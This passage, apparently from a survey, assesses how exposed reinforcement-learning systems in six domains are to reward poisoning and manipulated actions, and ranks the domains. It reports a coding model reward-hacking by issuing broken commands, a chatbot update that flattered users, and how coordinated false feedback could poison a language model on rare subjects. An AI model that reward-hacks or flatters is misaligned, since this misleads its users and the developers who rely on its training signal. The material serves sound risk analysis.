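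Agents that learn together may not recover after an attack ends. Suppose an attacker has trained two signals, West and East, to favour the side street, the worse of their two equilibria. The attacker then leaves, and both signals receive true rewards and explore at the same rate as before. When West tries the main road, East is nearly always on the side street, so West's average reward for the main road is only about 0.22, compared with about 0.50 for the side street. Both signals are therefore likely to keep favouring the side street.

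Mutual defection in the two-agent game is less stable. An agent that tries cooperating while the other defects earns 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the true rewards lead the agents away from the attacker's target. A group is more likely to recover if the target is not an equilibrium of the real game.

The experiments on recovery involve single learners or special methods. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) attacked a program that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart. The program recovered during the attack when 20% or 40% of steps were affected, but did not recover during the experiment when 80% or 100% were. It learned from stored records of past steps, and those from before the attack reduced its effect for about 50,000 steps. By the same reasoning, false records could keep misleading a learner for about as long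 after an attack ended.

*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, describes an attack by Han and colleagues that reversed the sign of rewards. The attack delayed learning, but the agent still found the best actions given enough time. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports restoring poisoned policies within two episodes in a simulated grid world, but with a purpose-built mechanism that lets agents share knowledge and adapt a model to their current environment. These experiments don't measure how an ordinary learner recovers after an attack ends.

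In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server. Most backdoors planted through these updates disappear if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly, but they last longer if the attacker hides them in parts of the model that training seldom uses (NIST, 2025).

### Attackers who need no break-in

The objection is weaker where outsiders supply the reward. If a shopping site learns from clicks which products to recommend, a seller can click on its own products to teach the site to favour them. The seller doesn't control the site, so it may have no other way to get them recommended.

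Rangi and colleagues mention hackers and competitors as threats to recommender systems. They also describe poachers falsifying the rewards and actions of drones that learn to patrol a conservation area. The poachers would need access to the drones' communications to do this directly. But if the drones' reward depended on how many snares rangers found, poachers could influence it by moving their snares.

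However, an outsider who can't see what the system has learned is at a disadvantage. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares an attacker who adapts to the learner's internal state with one who follows a fixed plan. If the limits on the false rewards are loose enough, the adaptive attacker can make the learner adopt the target policy in polynomial time, while the fixed plan takes exponential time. For example, if the times were $n^2$ and $2^n$ steps for a problem of size $n$, then at $n = 20$ the adaptive attacker would need 400 steps and the fixed-plan attacker about a million. A competitor who only sends false clicks is probably closer to the fixed-plan attacker.

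### What real attackers have done

NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. It nevertheless lists three documented cases:

- In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that it would let other malicious emails through.
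- Attackers submitted slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a sharing platform used by VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files. VirusTotal then misclassified the family.

All three systems kept updating on data from outsiders, a weakness they share with online reinforcement learners. But NIST doesn't describe any of them as reinforcement learning, and its list includes no confirmed attack on a deployed reinforcement learning system. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the list is only a selection of examples from March 2025, and companies may not notice or disclose attacks.

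Many other attacks on AI leave the learned model unchanged. ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. This is closer to sensor spoofing, because the system would work normally once the attacker took off the mask. Using an engineer's stolen password to change a traffic signal's timing is an ordinary intrusion. A poisoned learner, however, keeps making the wrong choice after the false data stop, at least until it relearns.

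Real attackers also tend to use simpler methods than researchers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this is why security staff have given little priority to defences against sophisticated attacks on machine learning. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 designed to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating which tiny changes would mislead the detector most.

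*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't inspect such a model or query it freely, so blind changes to network traffic are more practical than calculated ones. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model by itself, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

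A successful attack on a live product may be weak evidence of risk. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mainly from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI kept by the American non-profit MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker would want.

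Motive also matters in these domains. The colluding drivers in Qu and colleagues' simulation saved about 14 seconds per journey, which few people would risk prosecution for. A trader, or a company that wants a chatbot to promote its product, could make money from an attack. A saboteur or an enemy state may be content with disruption.

### Rewards from the public

Language models are the clearest examples of deployed systems whose rewards outsiders can influence. Cursor, which makes programming software, has a model called Composer that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the updates made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code and reduced dissatisfied replies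 by 3.13%.

Composer has also exploited flaws in its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. This was reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues report no outside attack. But users who coordinated their responses could influence the same reward.

A few hostile users would have little effect on the model as a whole, because each update uses billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). They might have more effect on what the model learns about a rare subject. Suppose an update uses 1,000,000 user responses, and 400 of them are about one obscure piece of software. If attackers added 100 false responses about that software, these would make up about 0.01% of all responses but 20% of those about the software.

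Cursor tests each new version before release, but these tests can miss a change that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The update included several changes, among them a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse.

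The updated model had done well in most tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. There was no attacker, and the ratings were presumably sincere. A coordinated group would have to shift the ratings enough to affect training, and OpenAI doesn't say how many ratings that would take.

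### Five questions about exposure

A domain's exposure depends on more than whether an attack works in simulation. Five questions cover the main differences:

1. Can outsiders supply the data? If so, an attacker may not have to break into anything.
2. Does the system learn in use? If not, false rewards matter only when developers retrain it.
3. Do agents depend on one another? If they do, the damage can spread.
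4. How bad is the worst outcome? A delay of 20 seconds and a collision need different levels of protection.
5. Do independent safeguards stop that outcome? A safeguard counts only if the attack doesn't mislead it too.

| Domain | Outsiders supply data? | Learns in use? | Agents depend on one another? | Worst plausible outcome | Independent safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic signals** | Yes, if signals rely on vehicle reports | No clear case | Yes, through traffic and shared counts | Long delays, including for ambulances | They block conflicting greens but not delay |
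| **Road vehicles** | Yes, through signs, objects and driving | Unclear | Strongly, where paths cross | Fatal collision | Partial; emergency braking may share misled sensors |
| **Electricity grids** | Some, through solar plants and batteries | No clear case | Strongly, through voltage and power flows | Widespread blackout | Relays protect equipment but may cut supply |
| **Robot teams and drones** | Yes in public or hostile areas, less in a closed warehouse | Retraining between flights is possible | Strongly in a coordinated team | Deaths or military escalation | Safety pilots in tests; fewer on uncrewed aircraft |
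| **Trading** | Yes, every trade can affect prices | Unknown | Strongly, through prices | Large losses or a market crash | Trading pauses catch large moves but not small ones |
| **Language-model training** | Yes, through labels and user feedback | Yes, in some products | Usually weakly | Harmful advice or faulty code for many users | Tests and withdrawal of bad updates, after some delay |

A high score on one question doesn't always make up for a low score on another. A blackout is far worse than a flattering chatbot, but an attacker can't cause a blackout with false rewards if the grid's controllers never learn from those rewards.

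### Two rankings

The rankings below are a judgement, because no experiment has compared all six domains under the same conditions. They are based on how the systems appear to work now. False rewards work only against a system that learns. To change actions, an attacker must control the command path between the policy and the equipment.

| Place | False rewards | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Language-model training | Robot teams and drones |
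| **2** | Trading | Electricity grids |
| **3** | Traffic signals | Road vehicles |
| **4** | Robot teams and drones | Traffic signals |
| **5** | Road vehicles | Trading |
| **6** | Electricity grids | Language-model training |

Language-model training is the domain most exposed to false rewards because it is the only one where outsiders clearly supply the feedback and deployed products clearly learn from it. Trading comes second because a trading agent's reward is just as open to outside influence, but it is unclear how many live systems keep learning after deployment. Traffic signals come third because the same vehicle reports could determine both observations and rewards, but no known controller yet learns from those reports while running real signals.

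The last three domains rank close together. Developers of drones and vehicles may retrain on records from earlier use, which gives an attacker an occasional chance to poison them. A grid controller's reward would probably come from the operator's own meters, but the software that monitors a plant for attacks may be easier to poison. NIST notes that engineers often retrain such detectors on data from the running plant, so an attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during retraining can make a later attack look normal.

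Robot teams and drones are the most exposed to attacks that change agents' actions, because some depend on radio or satellite links and an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to take over. A warehouse robot with a separate emergency stop would rank much lower. Power grids come second because they connect many solar inverters with many different owners. Anyone who owns an inverter already controls its commands, and an intruder who reached a manufacturer's update server might control thousands of them.

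A car's owner controls only one car, but a remote attacker would have to break into other cars' systems to change their steering or braking. An attacker who got into a signal cabinet would still be constrained by the conflict monitor. Changing a trading firm's orders could cost it a lot of money but is less likely to kill anyone. To change a language model's actions during training, an attacker would have to get inside the developer's computers, where they could probably do worse things more easily.

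Neither ranking covers false observations, which are probably the most practical way to mislead a frozen policy. Traffic signals that rely on vehicle reports look easiest to disrupt, since drivers need only exaggerate those reports. Attacks on vehicles and drones could do more harm. NIST refers to known cases in which altered images caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes.

### Facts that would change the order

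Traffic signals would rank above trading for exposure to false rewards, and perhaps first, if a signal manufacturer introduced online learning with rewards based on vehicle reports. Trading would fall to the lower half of the ranking if firms showed that they freeze their policies before use. Language-model training would also rank lower if developers showed that false feedback from coordinated accounts has little effect, even on rare subjects.

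The ranking for attacks that change agents' actions depends more on engineering details. Grids would rank first if operators let learned policies control thousands of inverters through one shared command system, without fixed limits on each device. Robot teams would rank lower if developers gave each machine an independent stop that an attacker couldn't disable over the radio link. Road vehicles would rank higher if a manufacturer's central system could send driving commands to a whole fleet.

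A confirmed attack on a deployed reinforcement learner would be stronger evidence than any of these arguments, especially if investigators could tell whether the attacker had changed the system's learned policy or only its observations.
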